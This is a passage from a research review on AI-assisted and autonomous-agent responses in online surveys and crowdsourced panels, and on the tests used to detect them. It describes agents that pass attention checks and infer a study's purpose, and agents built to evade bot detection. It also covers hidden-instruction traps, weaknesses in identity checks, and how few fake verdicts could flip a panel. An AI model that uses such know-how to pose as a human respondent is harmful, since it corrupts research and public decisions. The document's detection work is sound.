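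Light editing by a language model is much harder to detect than full generation. In *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) took answers from three surveys that predate LLMs and had models either write new answers or polish the human ones. They measured how often a detector would rate a random AI answer as more machine-like than a random human one, where guessing gives 50%. The best detector for each survey scored 81–93% on fully generated answers and only 64–74% on polished ones. Someone who has a chatbot correct the grammar of an opinion is therefore likely to go unnoticed, though the opinion may still be their own.

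### Keystrokes and pasted text

A survey page can record keystrokes and paste events, which show how a participant entered an answer. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* (2026) analysed these records from 928 people in three Prolific studies between May and July 2025. A script flagged anyone who pasted text or pressed too few keys for the length of the answer. The researchers then checked each flagged case by hand to see whether the person could have typed the final text. About 9% could not have, even though the studies had tried to deter AI use. The text might have come from another person instead of a chatbot, and flagged participants were more than twice as likely as others to share a location with someone else in the study.

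Pasting alone is much weaker evidence. In the Mechanical Turk study, 41 of the 46 summaries involved some pasting, but the classifier labelled 26 of those 41 as human-written at its stricter cut-off. Many workers had copied phrases from the abstract and rearranged them.

A widely noticed figure of 45% needs the same caution. In the introduction to *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025) report that up to 45% of submissions contained evidently LLM-mediated responses. In their fuller account of the study, 45% is the share of participants in a Prolific pilot who copied or pasted something on a page with an open-ended question. That would include a person who copied an unfamiliar word to look it up. Some answers plainly came from a chatbot, but Rilla and colleagues did not count those separately.

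The main study blocked pasting and added other safeguards, and 4.7% of participants tried to copy or paste. The page also contained an instruction in white text, invisible to people but readable by software, to use the word "hazelnut". The word appeared in 1.6% of participants' answers. A few people passed every check but submitted identical nonsense.

Xu and Malkin (2026, *A Penny for Your Prompts*) used a stricter rule in a July and August 2025 survey about delivery drones and privacy. They suspected participants of using an LLM if they had both copied at least ten words of the survey and pasted at least ten words from elsewhere, or if they had pasted something into every open-ended answer. They also counted anyone who pasted text from a chatbot's interface (one person had copied the words "Ask ChatGPT" along with the answer) or who admitted using an LLM.

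By this rule, four of 50 people on Prolific (8%) and 41 of 49 on Mechanical Turk (84%) had used a language model. With only 50 people, the true rate on Prolific could be from about 2% to 19%. A version of the survey twice as long had one suspected case among another 50 people, so length did not seem to matter, at least up to ten minutes. On Mechanical Turk, 41% of participants had closely related internet addresses, which suggests that some were working together.

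Logs miss anyone who retypes a chatbot's answer or photographs the screen with a phone. They can also produce false positives. Prolific advises researchers against adding their own checks of typing speed or whether the survey window stays in view, because these wrongly flag fast typists and people working from notes.

### What participants admit

Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025), in *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, asked people on Prolific directly, and 34% said they had used LLMs to help answer open-ended survey questions. *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate* (Zulkey, 2024) reports that the researchers surveyed about 800 people and promised that admitting AI use would not affect their eligibility for future studies. About a quarter said they used AI sometimes, and fewer than a tenth said they used it very frequently. The most common reason was needing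 help to express their thoughts.

The 34% counts people who have ever used an LLM for this purpose, so it is a poor guide to how many answers in a given study are LLM-assisted. Suppose a quarter of participants use an LLM for one open-ended answer in five, and another 9% use one for four in five. Assisted answers would then make up about 12% of all answers (5% from the first group and 7% from the second). The survey's 34% and the keystroke study's 9% could therefore both be right about the same platform.

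Newer Prolific users, men, Black participants, Republicans and people with a college education were more likely to report using AI. As with attention checks, excluding everyone who uses an LLM would therefore skew a sample in ways that refilling quotas would not correct.

Many workers who use language models do not admit it. In the Prolific experiment with 720 workers, Veselovsky and colleagues identified 31 who had almost certainly used ChatGPT, because they had finished impossibly fast or pasted in pieces of its web page. Only 11 of them admitted it. Another 31 of the remaining 689 workers also admitted using it, bringing the total to 42, or 6%. The classifier's estimate of use was 27.6% without restrictions and still 15.9% under a combination of deterrents. In the drone survey, nobody on Prolific admitted using a language model, including the five people whose pasting looked suspicious.

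Admissions may still be useful for comparing platforms. *Generative AI in Crowdwork for Web and Social Media Research* (Christoforou, Demartini and Otterbacher, 2024) surveyed workers on three platforms at two points in time. Reported use did not change over that period, but Mechanical Turk workers reported using generative AI much more often than those on Clickworker and Prolific. Xu and Malkin's paste records show the same gap between Mechanical Turk and Prolific, so differences in candour are unlikely to explain all of it.

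Researchers' impressions are a poor substitute for measurement. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 people, including some with no crowdsourcing experience. Of the 100 researchers who had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed LLM-generated ones. Of these 44, 28 relied on an AI-like writing style and 28 on unusually fast completion. Speed is a doubtful sign of LLM use. In the drone survey, suspected LLM users took a median of ten minutes and everyone else took six, although the difference was not statistically significant. Nine of the 155 people surveyed about crowdsourcing admitted using generative AI to fill in parts of that survey.

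### Why the estimates differ so widely

| Study | Platform and date | Task | What counted as use | Deterrents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues | Mechanical Turk, June 2023 | Summarise an abstract | Classifier | None | 33–46% |
| Veselovsky and colleagues | Prolific, 2023 | Summarise an abstract | Classifier | None | 28–35% |
| Zhang, Xu and Alvero | Prolific, by 2024 | Any open-ended question | Admits ever using an LLM | – | 34% |
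| Rilla and colleagues, pilot | Prolific, by 2025 | Open-ended question | Any copying or pasting | None | 45% |
| *Chatbots Are Undermining* | Prolific, May–July 2025 | Three behavioural studies | Keystrokes, checked by hand | Yes | About 9% |
| Xu and Malkin | Prolific, July–August 2025 | Short opinion survey | Pattern of pasting, or admission | None | 8% |
| Xu and Malkin | Prolific, July–August 2025 | Short opinion survey | Pattern of pasting, or admission | Request | 0% |
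| Xu and Malkin | Mechanical Turk, July–August 2025 | Short opinion survey | Pattern of pasting, or admission | None | 84% |

The studies differ in several ways at once. An LLM saves workers a lot of effort on a summarising task, where they can paste the source text into a chatbot and must submit 100 words. It saves less on a question about drones that they can answer in a few words. The 45% figure also includes behaviour that often has nothing to do with LLMs, while the two lowest figures come from rules designed to exclude innocent pasting and may miss some LLM users. Deterrents probably explain part of the gap too.

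The measured rate of language model use on Prolific fell from about a third in 2023 to under a tenth in 2025, even as chatbots became more popular. Prolific introduced its own check for LLM-written answers in May 2025, just as data collection for the two low estimates was beginning, and this may have discouraged some people from using LLMs. But the 2023 and 2025 estimates used different tasks and measures, so the fall doesn't prove that behaviour changed. Repeating the summarising task on Prolific with the original classifier would be a better test, although newer models may write in ways the classifier was not trained to recognise.

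The newest of these figures are from the summer of 2025, and chatbots have since become more capable and easier to use inside a browser. The review *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* (2026) rates text-heavy tasks as the highest risk and supervised or identity-checked settings as lower risk. The risk for debate judging falls somewhere between that of the summary task and that of the drone survey, because judges have several hundred words to read, which they could easily copy into a chatbot, but may only have to click on a winner.

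### Deterrents and their side effects

Veselovsky and colleagues tested two kinds of deterrent on their 720 workers, requests and technical hurdles. Some workers were asked directly not to use LLMs, some were asked indirectly, by being told to summarise "in your own words", and some got neither request. The page also showed the abstract as an image, disabled copying and pasting, or did neither. Each of the nine combinations had about 80 workers. A direct request together with an image cut estimated use from 27.6% to 15.9%. Taken separately, the direct request and both technical hurdles had significant effects, but the indirect request did not.

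The hurdles probably work by making an LLM less convenient. Workers who admitted using one spent 22% less time on the task overall, but the time saved was not statistically significant when a hurdle was in place. Images have since become a weaker obstacle because chatbots can now read screenshots.

Both kinds of deterrent have drawbacks. Workers who had read the direct request wrote summaries that kept fewer of the abstract's key terms, even among the apparently human summaries. Disabling paste removes some of the best evidence of who used an LLM. Velutharambath and colleagues add that a warning might give participants the idea of using one.

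Xu and Malkin's results suggest that the same measure can work differently on another platform. When they asked a group on Prolific to promise not to use AI, the number of suspected users fell from four in 50 to none, a change small enough to be due to chance. On Mechanical Turk they disabled copying and pasting, but at least 27.5% of participants still seemed to have used an LLM. The restriction also didn't make everyone willing to do the work themselves, since another 29% gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about how companies should handle data. About 14% sent no keystroke data, probably because they had switched off the script that collected it.

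Clearer instructions may help people who would rather answer honestly. Many of the LLM users in Zhang, Xu and Alvero's survey said they turned to AI when instructions were unclear, and Janet Xu, one of the researchers, told Zulkey that confused or frustrated participants stop paying full attention. *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data* (Celebi, Exley and colleagues, 2026) recommends recruiting broadly for a first study, then inviting only the people who gave high-quality answers to take part in the main one. Like strict attention checks, this could make a panel less representative of the public, because the people who pass may differ from those who fail.

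### Good answers that resemble one another

LLM-assisted answers often score higher than unassisted ones on the usual measures of quality. Prolific summaries that the classifier labelled synthetic kept 40% of the abstract's key terms, compared with 31% for those it labelled human. Earlier research found that this measure agrees closely with people's ratings of quality. Participants flagged in the 2026 keystroke study outscored the others by up to 1.5 standard deviations. A researcher who kept only the best answers would therefore keep a larger share of the assisted answers than of the unassisted ones.

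The same participants were less consistent on questionnaire scales, where related items should get similar answers. A likely explanation is that they had a chatbot do the writing and clicked through the scales without much thought.

Assisted answers also resemble one another. On a measure of similarity between summaries, the synthetic group scored 46% and the human group 27%. Part of this gap may come from the method, because a classifier trained to recognise ChatGPT's style will pick out texts that share that style. Zhang, Xu and Alvero avoided this problem by comparing human answers from three studies conducted before ChatGPT's release with LLM answers to the same questions. The LLM answers were again more alike, and more positive, especially about social groups. People used more concrete and emotional language, including dehumanising remarks about Black Americans, Democrats and Republicans.

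This politeness is a problem in a survey, which is supposed to record hostility where it exists, though it would improve most other writing. Zulkey describes how a workplace survey full of chatbot answers could lead a company to believe it had no problem with discrimination. A participant who has an opinion and asks a chatbot for help wording it still contributes that opinion, but one who asks the chatbot what people think contributes the model's version of a typical view.

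LLM-assisted answers can each mention more themes but vary less as a group. When Xu and Malkin asked how drone operators should handle people's data, suspected LLM answers mentioned a median of four themes and the others one, yet the suspected answers were closer to each other in meaning. Of the suspected answers, 11% asked for the data to be deleted, compared with 30% of the rest. However, 41 of the 46 suspected users were on Mechanical Turk, while 145 of the 153 other participants were on Prolific, so the choice of platform could also explain these differences.

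### Verdicts with nothing typed

Judges often give their verdict on a debate with a single click, so there is no text for a classifier to examine and no pasted answer for a log to record. A judge could copy the debate into a chatbot, read its opinion and choose the same side. The log would show the copying but not what the judge did with the text, and it would show nothing if the judge photographed the screen instead. None of the prevalence estimates above covers this behaviour.

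The closest evidence comes from the multiple-choice questions in the drone survey. Only 67% of suspected LLM users answered a reading question correctly, compared with 91% of the others. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all got it right when Xu and Malkin tried them, so most of those who failed had probably clicked an answer themselves without reading. Suspected users also differed on six of nine opinion questions, and were, for example, more comfortable with a drone filming inside their bedroom. The difference between platforms again makes these results hard to interpret, but they suggest that people who use an LLM for written answers may answer multiple-choice questions carelessly.

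Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose a statistical test that does not need written responses. The researcher has an LLM answer all the questions, then groups the questions by the LLM's answer. Within each group, a worker gains a point for agreeing with another worker on the same question and loses a point for matching that worker's answer to a different question. A worker who copies the LLM gives the same answer throughout the group, so the gains and losses cancel out. A worker who thinks about each question should agree with others more often on the same question than on different ones.

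Suppose an LLM picks side A in every debate in a large set. In half of the debates, 80% of careful judges vote for A, and in the other half 40% do, for an average of 60%. A judge who copies the LLM matches a careful judge's vote 60% of the time, whether the two votes concern the same debate or different ones, and so scores zero. Two careful judges agree 68% of the time on the first kind of debate and 52% on the second, or 60% on average. Their votes on different debates match only 52% of the time, so a careful judge scores 0.08, the difference between the two rates. Even with many other judges for comparison, each judge would need to vote on about two dozen debates before a gap this small could be distinguished from chance.

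Zhang, Pang and colleagues compared this method with others on two sets of subjective labels, using simulated cheats, and found it the most reliable. It works best against workers who copy the LLM or click at random on some questions. Workers who form their own view first and then decide whether to defer to the LLM are harder to catch. The method also treats all workers as interchangeable, which is a problem when people hold different values. Members of a religious minority could judge every debate carefully, but by different standards, and agree with other workers so rarely that they scored no better than cheats.

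### How dilution weakens an experiment

LLM-assisted answers can hide a real effect even when they favour neither side. Suppose an experiment changes people's answers by an amount d on average, but a share f of the participants in each group give answers that don't respond to it at all. The measured effect is then:

measured effect = (1 − f) × d

The number of participants needed to detect an effect is proportional to one over its square, so the required sample grows by a factor of 1/(1 − f)². The following figures are for an experiment with a true effect of 10 percentage points that would need 400 participants if nobody used an LLM:

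| Share of unresponsive answers | Measured effect | Participants needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9.8 points | 417 |
| 9% | 9.1 points | 483 |
| 30% | 7.0 points | 816 |
| 45% | 5.5 points | 1,322 |

At the keystroke study's rate of 9%, the formula implies that the effect shrinks by 9% and the sample must be 21% larger. In the study's simulations, the effect shrank by 10% and the sample had to be up to 30% larger. The simulated figures may be higher because the flagged participants had high scores, which add variation to the data. If those participants average one standard deviation above everyone else, the required increase in sample size rises from 21% to about 31%.

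The formula assumes that unresponsive answers are equally common in both groups. Suppose one group reads a long text and the other a short one, and both texts leave people evenly split between two policies. If 30% of the first group and 10% of the second ask a chatbot, and it always picks the first policy, support for that policy will be 65% in the first group and 55% in the second. The experiment would show a 10-point effect where none exists, and a larger sample would only make the result look more certain.

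Researchers who cannot measure f can calculate how large it would have to be to overturn their result. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination* recommends analyses of this kind. If 56% of a panel votes for an answer, the worst case is that every LLM user voted for it. Removing those users would leave an even split if f were 12%. In this worst case, the 56% would remain a majority at the 9% found in the keystroke study but not at the 30% found on the summarising task.

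## Tests for autonomous AI respondents: what is possible and what has been found

An autonomous survey agent is an AI program that completes a whole survey in place of a person. If one joined a panel of debate judges, the researcher would count its verdict as a citizen's. Laboratory tests can show whether an agent can pass as a person, but to measure how many agents take part in real studies, researchers have to sample the platforms with a detector that works. The laboratory evidence is strong, but the two main counts, both from 2026, differ by a factor of at least six for Prolific.

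### An agent that passes the usual checks

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an agent around OpenAI's o4-mini model. In each run, the agent had a randomly drawn identity, including age, education, party and home state, and a memory of its earlier answers. Its general prompt of about 500 words contained instructions to answer as that person would, but no guidance on particular questions.

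Westwood gave the agent 20 attention checks, 300 times each. The checks covered following instructions, understanding a passage, reasoning logically and promising to pay attention. The agent made 10 errors in 6,000 attempts, a pass rate of 99.8%. It never claimed to have done something wildly implausible, such as visiting the moon. Westwood also tried "reverse shibboleths", tasks that are easy for a language model but too hard for most people, such as reciting the US Constitution word for word. The agent declined 97.7% of them.

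To save time, Westwood generated most of these answers directly from the model instead of having the agent complete a live survey page, so the 99.8% describes the quality of the answers and not the agent's ability to get past a platform's monitoring. He demonstrated the full process separately on Qualtrics, a survey program. He had no human sample for comparison. One weakness was that the agent named 74.8% of state capitals correctly, which Westwood considers unrealistically high for ordinary people.

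A few agents can change a result if they all favour the same side. Westwood took seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential election, averaging 1,599 participants, and calculated that between 10 and 52 false answers would have changed which candidate was ahead. The number needed depends on the size of the lead. If a debate panel of 500 splits 52% to 48%, the winning side leads by 20 people, so 21 added verdicts for the other side, or 4% of the enlarged panel, would reverse the result. Westwood acknowledges that an attacker would still need accounts on the platform and places in the study.

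Agents can also distort an experiment without being told to favour a result. Westwood repeated a study of whether Americans would support a military strike on another country, and the agent inferred the study's purpose in more than 84% of trials. Its support for a strike was 57% when the target was not a democracy and 23% when it was. Among people in an earlier replication, the figures were 50% and 41%. The effect was therefore 34 points for the agent and nine for people. Answers like these make an effect look larger, whereas careless answers usually make it look smaller. An agent that inferred the purpose of a comparison between debate and consultancy might likewise give answers that favour the expected result.

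### Disputed sightings

Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues suggested in a February 2026 letter, *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?*, that agents might already have entered experiments that measure reaction times. Their evidence came from 39 Prolific participants who responded to on-screen targets after a cue. People's reaction times usually include a long tail of slow responses, vary more when the average is slower, and resemble those on the trials just before. Several participants' reaction times lacked one or more of these patterns and looked more like random numbers the researchers had simulated.

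Chetverikov (2026), in *Online behavioral studies are safe for now*, reanalysed the data, compared them with an offline dataset from a similar task and called the concerns unfounded. Van der Stigchel and colleagues then agreed, in *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, that their three markers were not enough to establish that bots were in the data. They kept their warning about what agents can do and backed it with videos of bots performing three typical online experiments. They made the bots through prompting alone, which weakens Chetverikov's further argument that nobody would find it worthwhile to develop a bot for a particular task.

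Westwood and Samuel Frederick also replied to the original letter, under a title that called AI contamination "real and substantial". They audited one platform by looking at typing speed and pasting, according to *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026). These signs alone cannot distinguish an autonomous agent from a person who pastes in a chatbot's answer.

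Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, objected that this research conflates three things: a person using a language model to help with some answers, a person giving an agent the link to one survey, and an agent operating inside a panel without human involvement. The third is much harder to build, because the agent needs an account with a credible history and has to escape monitoring across many surveys. Rothschild and colleagues argued that Westwood had shown only that an agent can complete a survey someone gives it. They also complained that Westwood and Frederick had not published their questionnaire or their sampling and analysis methods, and had apparently not used the ordinary deterrents before counting.

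The journal that had published Westwood's paper rejected this reply in May 2026, and the reply's five writers posted it themselves. One of them, Andrew Gordon, works for Prolific, and David Rothschild used to advise the company. Their criticism that Westwood withheld his code is only partly right. He released the code that generates and analyses the answers but held back the scripts that submit them to a survey, to prevent misuse. Outsiders would need those scripts to test whether his agent could survive on a monitored platform.

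### Why a failed test need not mean an agent

*Authenticity checks* (Gordon, 2026) describes how Prolific tested its own detector against six other methods. The company recruited 125 of its participants with the highest approval ratings and ran five agents through the same survey 25 times each. Four agents used commercial AI products, and Prolific's engineers designed the fifth to avoid detection.

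| Method | Agents caught | People correctly passed |
|---|---|---|
| Prolific's bot check | 100% | 100% |
| Mouse movements | 94% | 96% |
| reCAPTCHA, an automated score of how human a visitor seems | 96% | 93% |
| Visual illusions | 100% | 71% |
| Reverse shibboleths | 47% | 69% |
| Attention checks | 32% | 86% |
| Consistency between paired questions | 30% | 85% |

When agents are rare, even a good test flags mostly people. Suppose 10 of a panel's 1,000 members are agents. At the rates in the table, reCAPTCHA would flag all or nearly all of the agents along with about 69 people, so only about one in eight flagged participants would be an agent. A researcher who reported everyone flagged as AI would estimate contamination at 8% when the true figure was 1%.

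Researchers have wrongly attributed poor-quality responses to bots before. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes a 2022 paper in which Webb and Tangney concluded that less than 3% of the questionnaire responses in their sample came from humans. They attributed the poor-quality responses to bots, but later papers argued that most such responses come from people.

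Harder tests can also exclude real people. Nearly three in ten human participants from Prolific failed the visual illusions, and Westwood warns that difficult tasks may screen out people with less education and those answering in a second language. If so, a debate panel would lose some of the same people whom strict attention checks remove.

### Counts from real platforms

Gordon also led the larger of the two prevalence studies, the 2026 preprint *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*. It covered 5,200 participants in 13 conditions on 10 platforms. The main test, an automated check for signs of software at work in a participant's survey session, flagged 11–16% of responses on Mechanical Turk and at most 1% on every other platform.

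Even the responses flagged on Mechanical Turk may not have come from language models. They were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, whereas the AI agents that Gordon and colleagues ran through the survey outscored people on nearly every measure of quality. The flagged responses looked more like those of older, scripted bots.

Differences between groups of human participants were several times larger than any effect of agents or LLM-assisted answers. Direct panels, where a company manages its own participants, did better than hybrid platforms, which did better than marketplaces that combine several suppliers. *The AI agent debate in online research* (Bradley, 2026) puts the cost of a participant who met a 90% quality threshold at $8.26 on direct panels and $74.43 on marketplaces. Phelim Bradley is chief executive of Prolific, a direct panel that benefits from this comparison. The nine-sample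 study by Stagnaro and colleagues gives the ranking some outside support, since Prolific and Connect also did well in it.

Prolific funded the preprint and employs two of its authors, and a third used to advise the company. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that Westwood declined an invitation to collaborate. He pointed to Prolific's financial stake and said nobody could verify the claims, because the company had not given external researchers access to its detector. Natalia Pinzón of the University of California, Davis, who studies the integrity of survey data and had no part in the work, called it "rigorous". According to *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, platforms' countermeasures in general still lack independent validation against people trying to defeat them.

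The low count is only as reliable as the detector is at catching agents that Prolific neither chose nor built. A detection rate of 1% would mean that 2% of participants were agents if the detector missed half of them, and 10% if it missed nine in ten. The detector's perfect score on 125 runs is weak evidence that it catches other agents, because the runs came from only five agents. The preprint also used participants with high approval ratings, a filter that Prolific does not allow on its representative samples. A census-matched panel of debate judges could therefore contain more agents than the preprint found.

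Zhang and colleagues reported higher figures in a study published in October 2026. All nine work at universities, and they name no funder in their account of the methods and data. They tried 12 detection tests on commercial AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person, and so were known to be human. They kept the five tests that fewer than 2% of the people and more than 40% of the agents failed. These were a check of typing patterns, a reverse shibboleth in several parts, two tests with hidden instructions that only software would read, and reCAPTCHA.

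Zhang and colleagues counted any respondent who failed at least one of the five tests as a possible AI agent. By this rule, they flagged every commercial agent given a simple prompt and 2.4% of the people tested in person.

| Source | Participants | Failed the typing test | Failed at least one of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| In person | 211 | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 1.5% | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 3.8% | 8.6% |
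| Connect | 205 | 5.4% | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 7.9% | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 9.5% | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 102 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 37.0% | 41.0% |

Prolific's 6.0% is 12 of 200 participants, which was not significantly higher than the rate among people tested in person. Correcting for false alarms with the formula used earlier for text classifiers reduces it to 3.7%. Some of the remainder may still be human, because someone at home can look up the answer to a hard question or paste text from elsewhere, and either could lead to a failed test. People tested in person had less opportunity to do this because research assistants were nearby.

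The two studies probably disagree largely because their tests detect different behaviour. Prolific's detector is designed to detect automation, so a person who copies from a chatbot by hand should pass it, but could fail the typing test used by Zhang and colleagues. Their tests would miss some people who get help from a language model, but they cover more than automation. The samples also differed, and the smaller ones in the second study leave wide margins of error. Both studies still found far more suspicious responses on Mechanical Turk than on the other platforms.

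How well a test works also depends on its design. Reverse shibboleths performed barely better than chance in Prolific's testing, while the multipart version was the second most effective test in Zhang and colleagues' study. A method that worked on one survey may therefore not work on another.

### Agents built to escape

To find out whether better agents could have evaded the tests, Zhang and colleagues asked independent experts to build some. The experts built six agents without seeing the survey, and the tests detected all six. Another designer, who knew every test and could practise on the survey, built an agent that the tests never detected. However, this designer did not try to defeat reCAPTCHA, because that would have broken browsers' terms of use. The agent took 22.5 minutes to finish, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1.

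Westwood had estimated a cost of about five cents per survey, against typical pay of $1.50, which would make fraud very profitable. Zhang and colleagues concluded from the higher figure that sophisticated agents were unlikely to have gone unnoticed in large numbers, since nobody could earn money with them. This argument applies only to fraud for profit, and a company or campaign that wanted to sway a debate verdict would not need to make money. The 21 false verdicts needed to overturn the 52–48 result would cost about $130 at $6.23 each, though getting 21 accounts into the study would be harder than paying for them.

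The experiment also suggests that keeping tests secret matters, and Zhang and colleagues advise researchers to vary their tests so that designers of AI respondents cannot prepare for them. The most effective test needs typed text, which debate judges do not provide when they give a one-click verdict. Researchers could ask judges to type a short reason for the verdict, though this would make the task longer.

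These counts will also soon be out of date. Zhang and colleagues had already reported the same 6–41% range in a March 2026 preprint, so their figures describe the platforms in early 2026 or before. Gordon told Retraction Watch that he would not feel confident predicting even a couple of months ahead.

*The Bot Olympics* (Paris, 2026) describes a planned contest that could provide a more demanding test. The survey company CloudResearch is organising it, with a $50,000 prize pool. Outside teams would submit agents, and detection companies would try to tell 500 runs of each agent from 500 real people. Judges at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology would hold the answer key and count wrongly flagged people as well as missed agents. CloudResearch sells detection tools of its own, but the blind design would make it harder for any company to overstate how well its product works.

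### What identity checks prevent

Besides examining behaviour during a survey to detect AI agents, platforms can check identities to control who opens an account. Prolific and CloudResearch both do this. To join CloudResearch's Connect platform, people have to show government identification and match it with a selfie. Such checks make it difficult for one person to create hundreds of accounts and run an agent on each. Zhang and colleagues examined the platforms with low failure rates, including Prolific, and found that their enrolment procedures seem to rule out launching agents at scale.

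CloudResearch acknowledges that someone could get around its check with stolen identities or compromised accounts. A genuine participant could also pass the check and then have an AI agent complete the survey. Westwood makes the same objection to identity checks generally, and adds that they raise privacy concerns, especially on sensitive topics. Software that locks the screen during a survey would make it harder to hand the survey to an agent, but he considers it impractical because so many people answer on their phones.

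Asking for a name can even make a sample worse. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) reports a test that Pew Research Center ran on 11,114 American adults in November 2024. Pew asked participants for their name and address to look them up in a commercial database of registered voters. About half agreed, and Pew found a match for 73% of those. It counted anyone who said yes to at least 10 of 15 questions as a habitual yes-sayer, then compared the share of yes-sayers in the matched group with the share in the full sample.

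In the full sample 7% did this, compared with 12% of the matched participants. People who had declined to give their details were more trustworthy than those who agreed, with rates of 3% and 12%. Evidently many honest people valued their privacy, while some bogus participants supplied details that matched, possibly somebody else's. Checking documents and faces is stricter than checking a name and address, but it may put off people who are wary of handing over identification. If those people hold different views on surveillance or trust in technology, the check would bias a panel that judges debates on those subjects.

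Four trap questions, including one about whether the participant had ever visited the International Space Station, worked much better in Pew's test. Removing everyone who said yes to any of them reduced the share of habitual yes-sayers to 1%. These traps work against careless people and crude bots, but they would probably not stop an agent like Westwood's, which gave the plausible answer to similar questions every time.

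### What random invitations and meeting in person prevent

An AI agent cannot pose as a member of a citizens' assembly that meets in person. Inviting judges at random by post also protects their verdicts when they work at home. Mercer describes polls that recruit offline by random sampling as generally immune to bogus respondents, and Westwood thinks panels recruited from random addresses are likely immune to his kind of attack.

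An attacker, such as a campaign group, cannot choose who is invited. Climate Assembly UK's letters reached about one person in a thousand, so an attacker with 10,000 willing accomplices spread across the country could expect about ten of them to live in a household that received one. Even if all ten volunteered, they would win fewer than one seat on average, because 1,715 people competed for 110 seats.

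Recruiting judges by letter does not ensure that they do the judging themselves. Someone invited to judge a debate at home could give the task to an AI agent, just as a verified Prolific member could, and the organiser would see only the finished verdict. Assembly members could also consult a chatbot on their phones during a break. Supervising the judging would prevent most of this, but the organiser would have to bring the judges to a room or watch them by video, and would lose much of the cost saving that made online judges attractive.

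## Experiments repeated on both kinds of sample

The most direct way to find out whether crowdworkers can replace a citizen panel is to put both through the same procedure and compare the results. The closest large study, *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024), did this with AI mediation instead of debate. It tested a mediator on thousands of crowdworkers, and then on 200 people recruited by the Sortition Foundation.

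### The Habermas Machine

The mediator, called the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, writes statements that people with different views might all endorse. Participants worked in groups of about five but never spoke to one another. Each spent five minutes writing an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted 16 group statements from these opinions, and a smaller model predicted how each participant would rank them. The system combined the predicted rankings, as in an election, and kept the winner. It repeated this process to give the group a choice of statements. In the assembly, groups chose from four, according to *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026).

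Participants then ranked the statements themselves, wrote criticisms of the most popular one and ranked a set of revised versions. Finally, they chose between the best original and the best revision. A round took about 15 minutes.

Before and after the session, participants also rated how far they agreed with a position on each question, such as "Taxes are too high". From these ratings Tessler and colleagues calculated how united each group was:

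group agreement = difference between the share who agree and the share who disagree

A group that splits 80% to 20% scores 60 points, and an evenly divided group scores zero. If one member of a five-person group switches sides and the split goes from 3–2 to 4–1, the score rises from 20 to 60. An average rise of eight points is equivalent to one such switch in every five groups.

### What recurred in the assembly

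*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, a later essay on the system, notes that people over 65 were under-represented among the online participants whose answers trained it. For the assembly, the Sortition Foundation used stratified random sampling to match the UK population on age, gender, ethnicity, socio-economic status and region. The foundation normally recruits by letter, so this sample probably also left out people who ignore the letters.

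| | Online participants | Assembly |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 1,692 in three cohorts | 200 |
| Time | Three questions in about an hour | Three weekly one-hour sessions |
| Questions | Varied between groups | The same nine for every group |
| Chose the revised statement over the original | 68%, 64% and 66% | A majority |
| Rise in group agreement | 8.6, 9.3 and 5.9 points | "Same significant increase" |
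| AI compared with human mediators | AI statement preferred 56% of the time (separate experiment) | Not tested |
| Mediation compared with reading others' opinions | No rise without mediation (separate experiment) | Not tested |

Endorsement of the group statements was also similarly high in both samples. The article plots the assembly's rise in agreement but does not state its size in the text, so the claim that the two samples matched rests mainly on both rises being statistically significant, which is a loose standard. The online estimates had standard errors of 1.5 to 1.9 points. If the assembly's estimate was about as precise, its rise could have differed from an online cohort's by five points, more than half of the typical effect, without the difference being significant.

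Tessler and colleagues write in their abstract that the assembly replicated their findings, but the two most demanding comparisons took place only online. In one, 439 people worked in groups where one member, trained and paid a bonus for success, wrote statements in competition with the AI. In the other, 372 people read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator, and agreement within their groups did not change. This result makes it unlikely that the online cohorts converged merely from learning what others thought, but the assembly had no such control group.

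The assembly reproduced a before-to-after change and a preference between two statements, but it did not repeat a comparison between people who received different treatments. An experiment comparing debate with a single adviser would need that kind of controlled comparison.

The study is more informative about recruitment than about assemblies in general. Both samples worked online under nearly the same procedure, which removes many of the differences that usually separate crowdworkers from citizen panels. Because neither sample met in person, the study cannot show what doing so would have changed. The assembly also skipped the usual phases of fact-finding and expert testimony.

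The assembly and the online experiments also differed in timing and questions. The assembly met in April and May 2023, while data collection for the whole project ran from January to August. Its nine questions covered subjects that earlier participants had rated as highly important, such as immigration and Brexit. If harder questions reduced the rise in agreement and more engaged members increased it, the two effects could have cancelled out unnoticed. Tessler and colleagues got similar results when they weighted online participants to correct for demographic imbalances, but the later essay still calls for targeted tests on particular population groups.

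### Effects and levels

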